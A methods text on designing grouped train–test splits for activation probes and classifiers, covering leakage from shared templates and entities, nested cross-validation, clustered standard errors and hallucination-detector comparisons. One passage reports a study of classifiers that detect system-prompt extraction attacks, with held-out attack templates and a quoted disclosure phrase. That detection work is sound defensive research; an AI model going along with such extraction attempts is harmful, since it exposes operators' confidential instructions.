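A researcher who held out only cities would report 88% and might conclude that the probe generalises well. In the other rows, new wordings lower the score more than new cities do. Templates and cities vary equally in this model, but the probe averages over 32 cities and only 8 templates, so the peculiarities of each template have more influence, and the remedy would be to use more templates.

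In the model, the two losses in margin add up. A real probe could score much lower on prompts where both the template and the city are new than the separate losses suggest. This could happen if the probe relies on the familiar city when only the template is new, and on the familiar template when only the city is new.

The crossed design needs a lot of data. If a researcher holds out a fraction p of the templates and q of the cities, (1 − p)(1 − q) of the combinations remain for training and pq have both a new template and a new city. At 20% each, these shares are 64% and 4%. The other 32% have only one new element, but they still can't be used for training. Holding out half of each gives 25% for training and 25% for the strictest test.

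The 32 prompts in the strictest test also come from only two templates. If one of those templates is unusual, the score will be unusual too, and adding more cities won't fix that. Rotating the held-out templates and cities would test every template-city combination once, with both the template and the city absent from training, but it would require 25 fits.

Researchers in other fields have used similar designs. *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity*, which predicts links between small RNA molecules and diseases, follows Park and Marcotte in sorting test pairs into four classes by whether the training data contain the molecule, the disease, both or neither.

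Zhang and colleagues used this design for attacks on system prompts. They held out 30% of 212 system prompts and 30% of the attack templates, then sampled combinations of prompts and attacks. From the combinations in which neither was held out, they used 80% for training (12,787 samples) and the rest as a baseline test.

Three of the classifiers compared appear below. "Input ending" uses the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input. "Confidential text" appends the opening tokens of the system prompt to the input and uses their probabilities. "Disclosure sentence", the main classifier, adds "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" and uses the probabilities of those words. The AUROCs are averages over the 11 models.

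| Test set | Samples | Input ending | Confidential text | Disclosure sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar attacks and system prompts | 3,197 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| New system prompts | 6,912 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| New attack templates | 7,104 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Both new | 3,072 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

New system prompts barely affect the input-ending classifier, but new attack templates lower its AUROC by about 0.21. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the classifier's reliance on surface patterns in the input. If they had held out only system prompts, it would have looked better than the classifier based on confidential text and almost as good as the main one.

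The harmless requests in the system-prompt experiments all came from one dataset, Natural Questions, so a classifier could do well on all four test sets by recognising questions of that kind. Holding out attack templates would not reveal this.

### When the entities cannot be separated

Some data can't be split by entity at all. In the study of invented identifiers, Li and colleagues tested how much a model's hidden states (activations) add to the information already available from its output. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they had 8,664 answers to 1,508 prompts, and 693 of the answers contained an identifier not in the catalogue. A baseline that combined the prompt, the answer, its token probabilities and agreement across repeated answers reached an AUROC of 0.9889. Adding hidden states raised this by only 0.0016.

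The identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826, higher than the 0.9286 from the full text of the answers. Whether an identifier is in the catalogue does not depend on the prompt, so a classifier that has seen an invented identifier in training can recognise the error when the identifier appears again. Li and colleagues mention memorisation as a possible explanation but do not separate its contribution from that of generalisation.

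The experiment had several estimands, or quantities it was meant to estimate. The main one was the gain from hidden states on new prompts. Another was the gain on new identifiers, which requires keeping each identifier on only one side of the train-test split. An answer can contain several identifiers, so one answer can link others that have no identifier in common. If one answer names A and B and another names B and C, both must go on the same side, along with every other answer that names A, B or C. Answers to the same prompt must also stay together. The resulting groups, called connected components, each contain all the answers linked by a chain of shared prompts or identifiers.

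Li and colleagues decided in advance not to estimate the gain on new identifiers if the largest component held more than 20% of the answers or if there were fewer than 25 components. They planned five test folds, so 25 components would average five per fold. There were only 17 components, and the largest held 8,595 of the 8,664 answers (99.2%), so they reported no estimate.

They tried two other ways of limiting the overlap:

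- **Vocabulary blocks.** They divided the identifiers into five fixed blocks and tested on one block at a time. The labels and hidden states for each block came only from the identifiers in that block. This left 6,085 answers. The baseline's AUROC was 0.809, hidden states alone reached 0.832, and adding hidden states to the baseline gained 0.0285 (95% confidence interval 0.0142 to 0.0434).
- **Invented identifiers only.** They kept prompts and invented identifiers on one side but allowed real identifiers on both. This produced 1,283 components, the largest with under 5% of the answers. The gain was 0.0142 (0.0087 to 0.0192), but the combined classifier could not be shown to beat identifiers alone.

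The gain from hidden states was therefore 9 to 18 times as large under these groupings as in the main analysis. Some of the increase may come from removing shared identifiers, which had made the baseline very strong. But the vocabulary-block result is not directly comparable because it uses different labels and hidden states.

Another problem with the second grouping is that it depends on the labels. An identifier that appears on both sides of this split must be real, so a classifier could do well by treating unfamiliar identifiers as errors. This may be why identifiers alone remained hard to outperform. Li and colleagues note that the direction of the bias is unknown and use the result only to check sensitivity to grouping.

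Another option is to discard records that link the training and test sets. For predicted interactions between proteins, *Multi-level machine learning prediction of protein–protein interactions in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes a procedure that trains only on pairs in which neither protein occurs in the test fold, and leaves out pairs with one protein from each set. This allows a clean split, but the result may not apply to the kinds of records that were discarded.

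Researchers who write their own prompts can often prevent the problem. Statements with one city each are easy to separate, while comparisons such as "Baghdad is closer to Basra than to Mosul" can soon link all the cities. The researcher can count the components before running the model. Li and colleagues could not count them in advance because the identifiers came from the model.

### When a grouped split is the wrong test

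Grouped splits are not always better. Medical researchers debated this in 2017, calling random splits "record-wise" and splits that keep all of a person's records together "subject-wise". Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argued that a tool for diagnosing new patients must be tested on new patients. Otherwise, a classifier can identify a person and repeat the diagnosis it learned for them.

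Saeb and colleagues compared random splits with splits by person on smartphone recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and climbing stairs. With random splits, the classification error was about 2% however many people were included. With splits by person, it was 27% for two people and fell to between 7% and 9% for 30. In simulated medical data, the error from splits by person was closer to the true error on new people. They then reviewed 62 published studies and found that 28 had used random splits. The median reported error was 5.6% in those studies and 13% in studies that split by person, although the two sets also differed in other ways.

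The paper's reviewers responded in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Little objected that leaving out one person can change the distribution of the data when people differ greatly. In a set of speech recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, the distribution of one feature differed significantly between each person and the rest. A classifier trained without a person's records may then miss part of the pattern it needs, which would make its test error too high. Estimates based on a few very different people also vary widely. And if all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, splitting by person doesn't remove the age confound, but readers may trust the result because the split looks rigorous. Little recommended finding and fixing the confound.

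Saeb and colleagues replied that a new patient is someone the classifier has never seen, so the test should include that difficulty. Varoquaux agreed that the intended use should determine the split, but accepted that a different split can measure a confound but not remove it.

The theorem by Rabinowicz and Rosset settles much of the disagreement. Little's model treats every record as a random draw from the same mixture of people, so it applies when those same people will provide more records. A random split is right in that case but wrong for new patients. The objections about variance and other confounds apply in both cases.

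They apply to templates as well. Suppose 2 of the 10 city templates contain "not" and both end up in the test set. The score then measures transfer from plain to negated statements, and it could be much lower than for a typical new wording. With so few templates, the choice of which two to hold out can affect the score more than the quality of the probe does. Saeb and colleagues also assume that people are recruited at random from the target population, but templates are rarely sampled at random from all the ways people write. Holding some out estimates how well the probe works on other templates the same person might have written, which may be a much narrower set.

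A random split is correct when the claim covers prompts that use the same templates and entities as the training prompts, in the same proportions. For example, a company might use a probe to monitor a program that always fills one of ten fixed templates from a fixed list of cities. The company then needs to know the probe's accuracy on templates seen in training, which a split by template would underestimate.

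Even in a random split, the two prompts in a matched pair may have to stay together. If new prompts in use will seldom have a twin in the training data, the researcher should assign whole pairs at random to the training or test set. If the classifier will be used on the same entities at a later time, the test set should contain later data, because a random split would let the classifier train on data from after some of the test examples. Random and grouped splits are identical when each record is its own group, as in a second task studied by Li and colleagues, which had one evaluated answer to each multiple-choice question.

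Researchers can also keep the random split and correct the score. Rabinowicz and Rosset derive such a correction for squared error, based on how strongly the predictions covary with the outcomes in cross-validation and in use. For templated prompts, researchers would need to estimate how similar a new template is to the old ones, so holding out templates is usually simpler.

Little suggested running both random splits and splits by subject, and treating an unexpected difference in scores as a sign that the classifier may be recognising individuals. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs, calls using both best practice because random splits overestimate performance and splits by subject underestimate it. In interpretability experiments, the true value may not lie between the two scores. In Yen's experiment the random split gave the lower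 score, and both scores could overestimate performance on a task with different wording.

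## Building the split and comparing it with a random one

Once researchers know which group each prompt belongs to, they can run both a random and a grouped split with little extra work. Most of the effort goes into establishing the groups. The difference between the two scores is easy to misread.

### Recording or recovering the groups

The program that fills the slots already has the template and the entities, so they are easiest to record when it writes the prompt. For the 800 city prompts, each record needs the template, the city, the country named, the number of the true–false pair and the label. If the prompts come from several sources, the record should also give the dataset and the task family. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, describes software for preventing and detecting leakage in biomedical data, and warns that no audit can reconstruct a grouping variable that the researcher left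 out.

Many existing datasets come as plain text without these records. The researcher can often recover the templates by replacing every city on a list with "[city]" and every country with "[country]", then converting the text to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces. Prompts that are now identical share a template. To get the entity groups, the researcher keeps the names and discards the rest.

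In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) used a similar clean-up, but without masking, to find repeated descriptions in 1.26 million purchase records from two US states. The share of test records with a match in training varied little across ten definitions of "the same text", from 54.7% to 61.9% for one state and from 60.6% to 61.6% for the other.

Masking misses names that aren't on the list and templates that differ by a word or two. To catch these, the researcher can compute the similarity of every pair of masked texts, link the pairs above some threshold, and put linked prompts in the same group. With only ten templates, reading them is quicker. The groups depend on the threshold. Korkmaz compared gene-expression profiles from 14 ovarian cancer studies, counting two profiles as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity was at least 0.995. Even with whole studies held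 out, 21,435 such pairs were split between the training and test sets.

The next step is to merge groups that share members. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, used two sets of questions that had 221 videos in common, so when they tested on one set, they also kept the other out of training. Merging is the safe choice when the researcher is unsure, but each merge leaves fewer independent groups, and repeated merging can produce one giant group, as it did with Li and colleagues' invented identifiers.

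### Assigning whole groups to folds

For cross-validation with ten templates and five parts, or folds, each fold gets two templates, or 160 prompts. The true and false labels in the city prompts stay balanced however the researcher assigns the templates. When groups differ in size or in their share of true prompts, a simple method is to assign them from largest to smallest, each to the fold furthest below its target for true and false prompts.

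The researcher should also spread features that affect difficulty across folds. For example, two templates that contain "not" should go in different folds unless the claim is about transfer to negated statements.

Ben-Ami and colleagues assigned groups to folds with GroupKFold, a standard routine that does not shuffle. It returns the same folds every time, so rerunning it with a new random seed doesn't show how much the score depends on the split. With ten templates, there are only 45 ways to hold out two, so a researcher can run them all.

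### Choosing the layer and other settings

Nested cross-validation uses a second set of folds inside the training data to choose the layer, so the test set does not affect the choice.

Ben-Ami and colleagues give a complete example. They studied models that answer questions about video and asked whether the activations indicate that the frames shown so far contain the evidence for an answer. Their groups were videos, but the same procedure works for templates:

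1. Divide the videos into five outer folds and set one aside for testing.
2. Divide the videos in the other four into three inner folds.
3. For each combination of layer and regularisation strength, train a probe on two inner folds and score the third. Repeat until each inner fold has been the test fold, and compute one AUROC from all the scores.
4. Train a probe with the best combination on all the outer training data, and score it on the outer test fold.
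5. Repeat for the other four outer folds.

They tried seven regularisation strengths and recorded activations at five depths, between 40% and 90% of the way through the model, as well as at the input. With three inner folds and five outer folds, the 35 combinations of depth and strength require 35 × 3 × 5 = 525 inner fits, plus 5 outer ones. This is practical for linear probes because the language model processes each prompt only once. For the ten city templates, each outer fold would hold out two, and the inner folds would divide the other eight into groups of three, three and two.

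The inner folds must also be grouped by template. If they were random, the outer score would still accurately estimate how the selected probe performs on new templates, but the selection would favour layers where a probe can fit the peculiarities of templates seen in training, even if another layer would work better on new ones.

The researcher can choose the token position in the inner search or fix it in advance. Ben-Ami and colleagues used the last token of the prompt for their main results. If the final probe needs a cut-off between "true" and "false", the researcher should choose that on the inner folds too, because a cut-off that suits familiar prompts may fail on new ones. When Ben-Ami and colleagues applied one of their probes unchanged to another benchmark, it still ranked the examples fairly well (AUROC 0.748). But at the old cut-off it labelled 99.3% of them "ready" and was right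 only 13.8% of the time. A new cut-off based on eight videos from that benchmark raised accuracy to 86.5%, although always giving the more common answer would have done about as well.

Pre-processing must also use only the training fold, as Ben-Ami and colleagues did when they standardised the activations. This includes computing principal components, selecting features and calculating the average activations used in ablations.

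They also found an error that a grouped split can introduce. In one experiment, each pair of prompts showed identical video frames but asked about different objects, only one of which was visible. The folds kept all questions about an object together, which separated the pairs. A control probe on the raw visual input alone should have scored 0.5, since the frames in a pair were the same, but it scored 0.069. When the folds kept pairs together, it scored exactly 0.5. The same effect lowered Yen's accuracy on NQ-Swap, so the researcher should check for pairs even after grouping by something else.

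The selected layer may differ between outer folds, so the final score describes the whole procedure and not one particular probe. The selections are worth reporting because large differences between folds can indicate that the data contain little signal. In Korkmaz's demonstration on random data, the penalties selected in three outer folds were 0.928, 0.838 and 0.003.

### Why the gap is not pure leakage

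Under the margin model used earlier, a random split of the city prompts would give an accuracy of 88%, and a split that holds out two templates would give 79%. Leakage explains only part of this 9-point gap, because the second split also trains on eight templates instead of ten. In the same model, a probe trained on all ten would reach 80% on an eleventh, so about 1 of the 9 points comes from having fewer templates. With four templates and one held out, the random split would give 92% and the held-out split 74%, and nearly 2 of the 18 points would come from training on one fewer template.

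The two splits can also differ in their test prompts. A single grouped split might hold out two long or awkward templates, which would lower the score even for a probe that had trained on them. Rotating through all the folds solves this problem, because both designs then test on each of the 800 prompts once.

Gupta's study shows how much the apparent size of leakage depends on the method of measurement. The task was to assign a commodity code to a short purchase description. Organisations buy the same things repeatedly, so about 61% of test records in a random split had a matching description in training. Gupta compared accuracy on these "seen" records with accuracy on new ones, and separately compared the random split with one grouped by description. The table gives the results for California, in percent. Gupta calculated the differences before rounding.

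| Classifier | Seen text, random split | New text, random split | Difference | All text, random split | All text, grouped split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 56.0 | 31.9 | 24.1 | 45.9 | 40.8 | 5.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 53.0 | 29.2 | 23.8 | 43.0 | 34.5 | 8.6 |
| DistilBERT | 54.0 | 29.6 | 24.4 | 43.8 | 40.4 | 3.4 |
| Nearest centroid | 28.7 | 15.7 | 13.0 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 1.3 |

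Naive Bayes, a simple word-based classifier, was 24 points less accurate on new text than on seen text in the random split, but its overall accuracy was only 5 points lower in the grouped split. One reason is that the new records in a random split are mostly rare purchases, which are probably harder to classify. If 80% of the records are in training, a description that occurs only once is always new when it appears in the test set. For a description that occurs five times, the chance that a test copy is new is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. In the grouped split every test record is new, including common purchases, and Naive Bayes got 40.8% of them right, compared with 31.9% of the new records in the random split.

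Gupta offers two other explanations. One is that near-duplicates remain on both sides of the grouped split, which is plausible. The other is that grouping makes the training set more varied, which is doubtful because a random split of the same size will on average put at least as many distinct descriptions in training.

How far the score drops when the split changes also depends on the classifier. Nearest neighbour, which copies the code of the most similar training record, lost 8.6 points, while DistilBERT, a small language model, lost 3.4. Gupta concludes that there is no standard correction to subtract from a published score. The split can also change which classifier looks better. On the Washington State data, nearest neighbour and DistilBERT were almost level under a random split (87.5% and 87.1%), but DistilBERT was ahead under the grouped one (83.0% against 79.5%). Gupta trained DistilBERT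 only once per setting, so these figures don't include variation between training runs.

### A matched comparison

To isolate the effect of sharing a template, a researcher can keep the test prompts and the amount of training data fixed and change only whether some training prompts use the test template.

For the city prompts, suppose the test set is the 16 statements about eight cities in the template "[City] lies in [country]". Both training sets use the other 32 cities and nine templates, which gives 9 × 32 × 2 = 576 prompts. The clean set uses the nine other templates. The exposed set replaces the 64 prompts from one of these with 64 from "[City] lies in [country]". The two sets have the same size, cities, balance of labels and number of templates.

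Repeating this for all ten templates and five blocks of eight cities tests every prompt under both conditions. The researcher should also vary which template the exposed set drops, because dropping a close paraphrase of the test template could matter more than dropping another one. In the margin model, the clean set gives 80% and the exposed set 89%. Since both tests use the same prompts, the researcher can take the difference between the two scores for each prompt and average the differences within each template.

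The size of the effect depends on what share of the training set uses the test template. Here that share is one ninth. If an experiment has only two templates, a random split makes the share about half, so a comparison meant to explain that experiment's score should use a similar share. The same design can measure the effect of sharing a city by keeping the templates fixed and swapping cities in and out.

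Korkmaz's cancer case study, which predicted three-year survival from gene expression, used a looser version of this approach. The most careful analysis had an AUROC of 0.610, and one with deliberate leaks had 0.810. Korkmaz moved from the first to the second in three steps. Dropping a feature-selection step added 0.072, replacing the split by study with a random one added 0.035, and adding features derived from the outcome added 0.093. Without the intermediate steps, a reader might have attributed the whole difference of 0.200 to the split.

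The two splits also used different amounts of training data, so even the 0.035 is not purely an effect of shared studies. It is also uncertain, because scores under the split by study had a standard deviation of 0.079 across the 14 studies, which gives their mean a standard error of about 0.021. Korkmaz also notes that each step's contribution depends on the order of the steps.

### How many independent prompts a test set is worth

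Prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so 500 test prompts that share templates provide less information than 500 independent ones. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called the underlying mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Psychologists routinely tested whether a result would hold for new participants, but not whether it would hold for new words or sentences. They then drew conclusions about language in general, although their statistics supported claims only about the words in the experiment. Clark argued that researchers should treat the words as a sample too, and the same argument applies to templates.

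The design effect measures the loss of information. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values of language models, gives the formula and credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish. If each template has m test prompts, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two prompts from the same template, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The formula follows from the variance of an average. The average of n independent scores, each with variance v, has variance v/n. Here, each score has covariance ρv with each of the m − 1 other scores from its template, which multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective number of prompts is n divided by the design effect, and the standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

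Suppose a test has 500 prompts from 10 templates, with ρ = 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the test is as precise as one with about 46 independent prompts. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points instead of 1.3. The table shows results for other numbers of templates and prompts.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Design effect | Effective prompts | Standard error at 90% accuracy (points) |
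|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 125 | 500 | 25.8 | 19 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 10.8 | 46 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 100.8 | 50 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 2.8 | 179 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 1.8 | 278 | 1.8 |

Using ten times as many prompts from the same ten templates barely reduces the standard error. The effective number of prompts cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, so here it stays at or below 50 however many prompts the researcher adds.

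The value of ρ has to come from data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which use the observed scores directly and don't require a separate estimate of ρ. If s is the score of prompt i in template g, s̄ is the overall average and n is the number of prompts, the formula is approximately

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_g ( Σ_i (s_ig − s̄) )² ).

For each template, the inner sum adds up how far its prompts lie above or below the average. These deviations cancel if they are unrelated, but build up if the whole template is easy or hard.

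For example, suppose ten templates with 50 prompts each have accuracies of 98, 98, 96, 96, 94, 94, 90, 88, 80 and 66%. The average is 90%, with an ordinary standard error of 1.3 points and a clustered standard error of 3.0. Most of the difference between the two errors comes from the template at 66%.

Miller found that clustering greatly increased the standard error on some common tests of language models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The same formula works for comparing two methods on the same prompts if s is replaced by the difference between their scores. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates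 clustered standard errors.

AUROC is not a simple average over prompts, so the researcher can use a group bootstrap instead of this formula. The researcher draws whole templates with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set, recomputes AUROC, and repeats this many times. Ben-Ami and colleagues resampled videos this way 1,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as their interval. They kept the trained probes fixed, so the interval doesn't include the variation from training on different videos. To include it, the researcher would have to retrain the probes on resampled groups and keep all copies of a group on the same side of each split.

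Clustering by template also does not account for similarity between prompts about the same city. If some cities are much harder than others, the researcher should cluster by both template and city.

### What three or four templates can show

These methods work poorly with few groups. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb from the economists Cameron and Miller that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters. It also reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small tests of language models and found that neither ordinary nor clustered intervals contained the true value as often as they should. They recommend Bayesian models, which can give each group its own accuracy. But these models must assume how accuracy varies between groups, and three or four templates provide little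 data for checking that assumption.

With only three templates, the group bootstrap gives an interval that is too narrow. It draws the worst template all three times in 1 of 27 samples, or 3.7% of the time, and the best template equally often. A "95% interval" cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the worst template's score to the best one's. If template scores follow a symmetric distribution, three random scores all fall on the same side of its centre a quarter of the time, so this interval contains the true average only 75% of the time.

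Success on a few templates is weak evidence about other wordings. If a probe failed on half of all comparable templates, it would still succeed on four randomly chosen ones 6% of the time. If all four had lower scores under a grouped split than under a random one, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.125. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six templates whose scores all change in the same direction.

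If a probe scores 52% on 200 prompts from one clearly worded new template, that result alone disproves the claim that it works in any wording. A paper with four held-out templates can report that its probe scored between 85% and 95% in four wordings it had not seen, and list the four scores. It shouldn't put a narrow interval around their average and present it as accuracy on new wordings in general.

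### Baselines and permutation tests

The simplest check is to predict the label from the template alone. The researcher scores each prompt by the fraction of prompts with the same template that are true, then computes AUROC. For the balanced city prompts, the result is exactly 0.5. If half the templates were 70% true and the other half 30% true, the AUROC would be 0.70, and a probe that scored 0.75 on a random split would be only 0.05 better than the template alone.

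Ben-Ami and colleagues built a broader version of this check into the program that created their data. Before they ran any model, the program tested how well each visible nuisance feature predicted the label, and it did not save the dataset if any AUROC was too far from 0.5 in either direction. An AUROC of 0.428 matters as much as one of 0.572 because a probe can reverse the sign. They then corrected the sampling procedure rather than loosening the limit.

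One such feature was elapsed time. When all the "not ready" video clips came from before the evidence appeared, elapsed time alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.950. Drawing those clips from both before and after the evidence appeared reduced the AUROC to 0.527. For templated prompts, useful features to check include length, negation and the frequency of each name.

A bag-of-words classifier tests many such cues at once. It should use the same folds as the probe and choose its settings in the same way. It can reveal problems even in data that look balanced. Suppose each of the 40 cities is in a different country, and the program picks one wrong country per city at random and uses it in all ten templates. Some countries will then appear only in true statements, and others mostly in false ones. Because these imbalances repeat in every template, a classifier that used only how often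 each country had been right or wrong would be correct about 68% of the time on new templates. Choosing the false statements' countries so that each country appears equally often in true and false statements removes the cue.

A permutation test shows what score the procedure would give if the labels carried no information. The researcher shuffles the labels, retrains the probe with the same folds, and repeats this many times. The shuffling should preserve the structure of the data. Shuffling within templates keeps each template's share of true prompts the same. If the data consist of true–false pairs, the researcher should randomly swap the two labels within each pair. With pairs like those in NQ-Swap, a random split would then give shuffled scores below 50%, which would show how much dividing pairs between the training and test sets lowers the score.

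The shuffled score can also be above 0.5. In one of Ben-Ami and colleagues' datasets, the share of positive examples ranged from 57% to 90% between video sources, so a probe could get some labels right by recognising the source. AUROC was 0.578 when labels were shuffled within groups, and this is the baseline for the real score of 0.827.

Korkmaz's simulations show that permutation tests are of little use for detecting leakage. The simulations used a faster version of the test, which trains the model once and shuffles the labels against its fixed predictions. The test was significant in 84.2% of runs when the data had real signal and no leakage, and in 7.8% when it had neither, slightly more than the intended 5%. A significant result therefore indicates that the predictions are related to the labels, but not whether leakage is the reason.

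Retraining after each shuffle corrects the excess of false positives, according to Korkmaz, but it can't separate leakage from signal. If each template has its own label direction, shuffling destroys that direction along with the general one. A random-split score that depends heavily on familiar templates will then be far above the shuffled scores.

A grouped split can also make a permutation test miss a problem. Korkmaz simulated data in which the outcome depended on the laboratory batch, and added each batch's average outcome as a feature. With 500 samples and no real signal, the test detected this in 98% of runs when the split did not hold out whole batches, but in only 2% when it did. For templated prompts, a permutation test on held-out templates may miss a link between template and label. Predicting the label from the template alone would reveal such a link directly.

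### What a paper should report

A description of the split can be very short. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, state in a footnote that they divided their data 80/10/10 and defined the splits by context, such as the prompt or question. For experiments with templated prompts, readers also need:

- the unit held out, and the rules for identifying and merging groups
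- the number of templates, entities and prompts in the training, validation and test sets, and how many templates and entities the sets share
- the data used to choose the layer, token position, regularisation and cut-off, and the values chosen in each fold
- the random and grouped scores, with the training size and number of training templates for each
- the score on every held-out template
- an interval that accounts for the groups, with the number of groups beside it
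- the scores from template identity, a bag of words and shuffled labels, using the same folds as the probe

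## Testing probes on new entities and questions

Several research groups have scored the same activation probe on test sets with and without questions, people or rules that appeared in its training data. Including them raised AUROC by more than 0.10 in some experiments and made no difference in others.

### New answers to familiar questions

The largest set of comparisons concerns hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are factually wrong. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, had two language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B, answer every question in four datasets ten times. The datasets contain between 440 and 9,960 questions. An answer counted as correct if it was similar enough to a reference answer, and as hallucinated otherwise. Three detectors then had to predict this label from the model's activations:

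- **HARP** projects the final-layer activations of each answer token onto 256 directions and scores them with a two-layer neural network. The highest token score becomes the score of the answer.
- **ACT-ViT** reduces the activations to a grid of 8 layers by 20 token positions and classifies the grid with a small transformer, the type of network that language models also use.
- **LOTUS**, the paper's own method, summarises the activations over all answer tokens in nine middle layers, compresses the summary to 896 numbers and classifies it with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

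Sharma and colleagues call a question "known" if the model answered it correctly at least once. For the grouped split, they put 75% of the known questions in the training set and 25% in the test set, keeping all ten answers to each question together. They also added every answer to the remaining, "unknown" questions to the test set. For the random split, they divided the individual answers in the same proportions. In the two datasets where they counted the overlap, 92.6% to 95.7% of known questions then had answers in both sets, close to the 94.4% that the overlap formula gives for groups of ten.

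The answers, labels, features and training procedure stayed the same, and the sizes of the two sets barely changed. The table gives the AUROC under the grouped split and then under the random split, each averaged over five runs.

| Model and dataset | HARP | LOTUS | ACT-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.677 → 0.810 | 0.793 → 0.911 | 0.791 → 0.829 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 0.775 → 0.852 | 0.878 → 0.940 | 0.854 → 0.876 |
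| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.888 → 0.925 | 0.917 → 0.941 | 0.928 → 0.936 |
| Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | 0.799 → 0.918 | 0.879 → 0.947 | 0.828 → 0.868 |
| LLaMA, NQ-Open | 0.806 → 0.866 | 0.854 → 0.920 | 0.830 → 0.874 |
| LLaMA, TruthfulQA | 0.796 → 0.848 | 0.892 → 0.944 | 0.891 → 0.907 |
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 0.825 → 0.881 | 0.847 → 0.895 | 0.878 → 0.897 |
| LLaMA, TyDiQA-GP | 0.750 → 0.857 | 0.825 → 0.901 | 0.794 → 0.847 |

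Scores were higher with the random split in all 24 comparisons, by 0.8 to 13.3 points. The average gain was 8.0 points for HARP, 6.4 for LOTUS and 3.0 for ACT-ViT.

Because the gains differ, the split also affects which detector looks best. LOTUS leads ACT-ViT by an average of 1.1 points on new questions and by 4.6 points under the random split. On TyDiQA-GP, HARP beats ACT-ViT under the random split but does worse than ACT-ViT on new questions, with both language models.

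Some individual gaps are imprecise. With Qwen on NQ-Open, the grouped test set contains only about 280 correct answers, and the LOTUS and ACT-ViT scores had a standard deviation of more than 5 points across runs. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size in any one row.

HARP's published AUROC for Qwen on NQ-Open is 0.840, and its released code splits the data by answer. Sharma and colleagues got 0.810 when they ran that code on their own set of answers, and 0.677 when they held out whole questions. Most of the drop from 0.840 to 0.677 therefore comes from the split.

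Part of the gap may be specific to this test design. The two test sets are similar in size, which suggests that the random one also includes the answers to the unknown questions. All these answers are hallucinated, and none of their questions occur in training. Under a random split, a detector can learn which known questions usually get correct answers and give new answers to them a low hallucination score. It cannot learn this about the unknown questions, so their answers would get middling scores and rank as more likely to be hallucinated. Sharma and colleagues do not measure how much this contributes to the gap.

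### Recognising hard questions

Even on new questions, a detector can get a high AUROC without assessing individual answers. The usual AUROC, which Sharma and colleagues call pooled, compares every hallucinated answer with every correct one. Most of these pairs come from different questions, so a detector that only identifies hard questions will rank many pairs correctly.

Suppose the test has two questions with ten answers each. The model got the easy question right nine times and the hard one right once. A detector gives every answer to the hard question a hallucination score of 0.9 and every answer to the easy one 0.1. There are 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer:

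- In 81 pairs, the hallucinated answer is to the hard question and the correct one is to the easy question, so the detector ranks them correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both answers are to the same question and have the same score. Each tie counts as half.
- In 1 pair, the order is wrong.

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the detector cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Within-question AUROC removes this advantage by comparing only answers to the same question:

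within-question AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

In the example, only the 18 tied pairs remain, so the result is 0.5. Any detector that gives all answers to a question the same score gets 0.5, however well it recognises hard questions. Questions whose answers are all correct or all hallucinated drop out because they have no pairs to compare. The remaining questions count in proportion to their number of pairs, which is 25 for a question with five correct and five hallucinated answers and 9 for one with a nine-to-one split.

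Sharma and colleagues report within-question AUROC for the grouped split on two of the datasets. On TruthfulQA, HARP's AUROC falls from 0.775 pooled to 0.678 within questions with Qwen, and from 0.796 to 0.678 with LLaMA, although LLaMA's within-question figure varied a lot between runs. LOTUS drops less, from 0.878 to 0.821 with Qwen and from 0.892 to 0.827 with LLaMA. A good part of HARP's performance on TruthfulQA therefore comes from differences between questions.

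That is not leakage, because the detector had never seen the test questions. Recognising hard questions is useful to a company that wants to flag unreliable answers, but it is weak evidence that the activations show whether a particular answer is true.

On TyDiQA-GP, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, the pooled and within-question scores differ by less than 3 points for all three detectors. Yet HARP scored 11.9 and 10.7 points higher there with the random split. So a detector may make little use of question difficulty on new questions and still score much higher when tested on questions that were in its training set.

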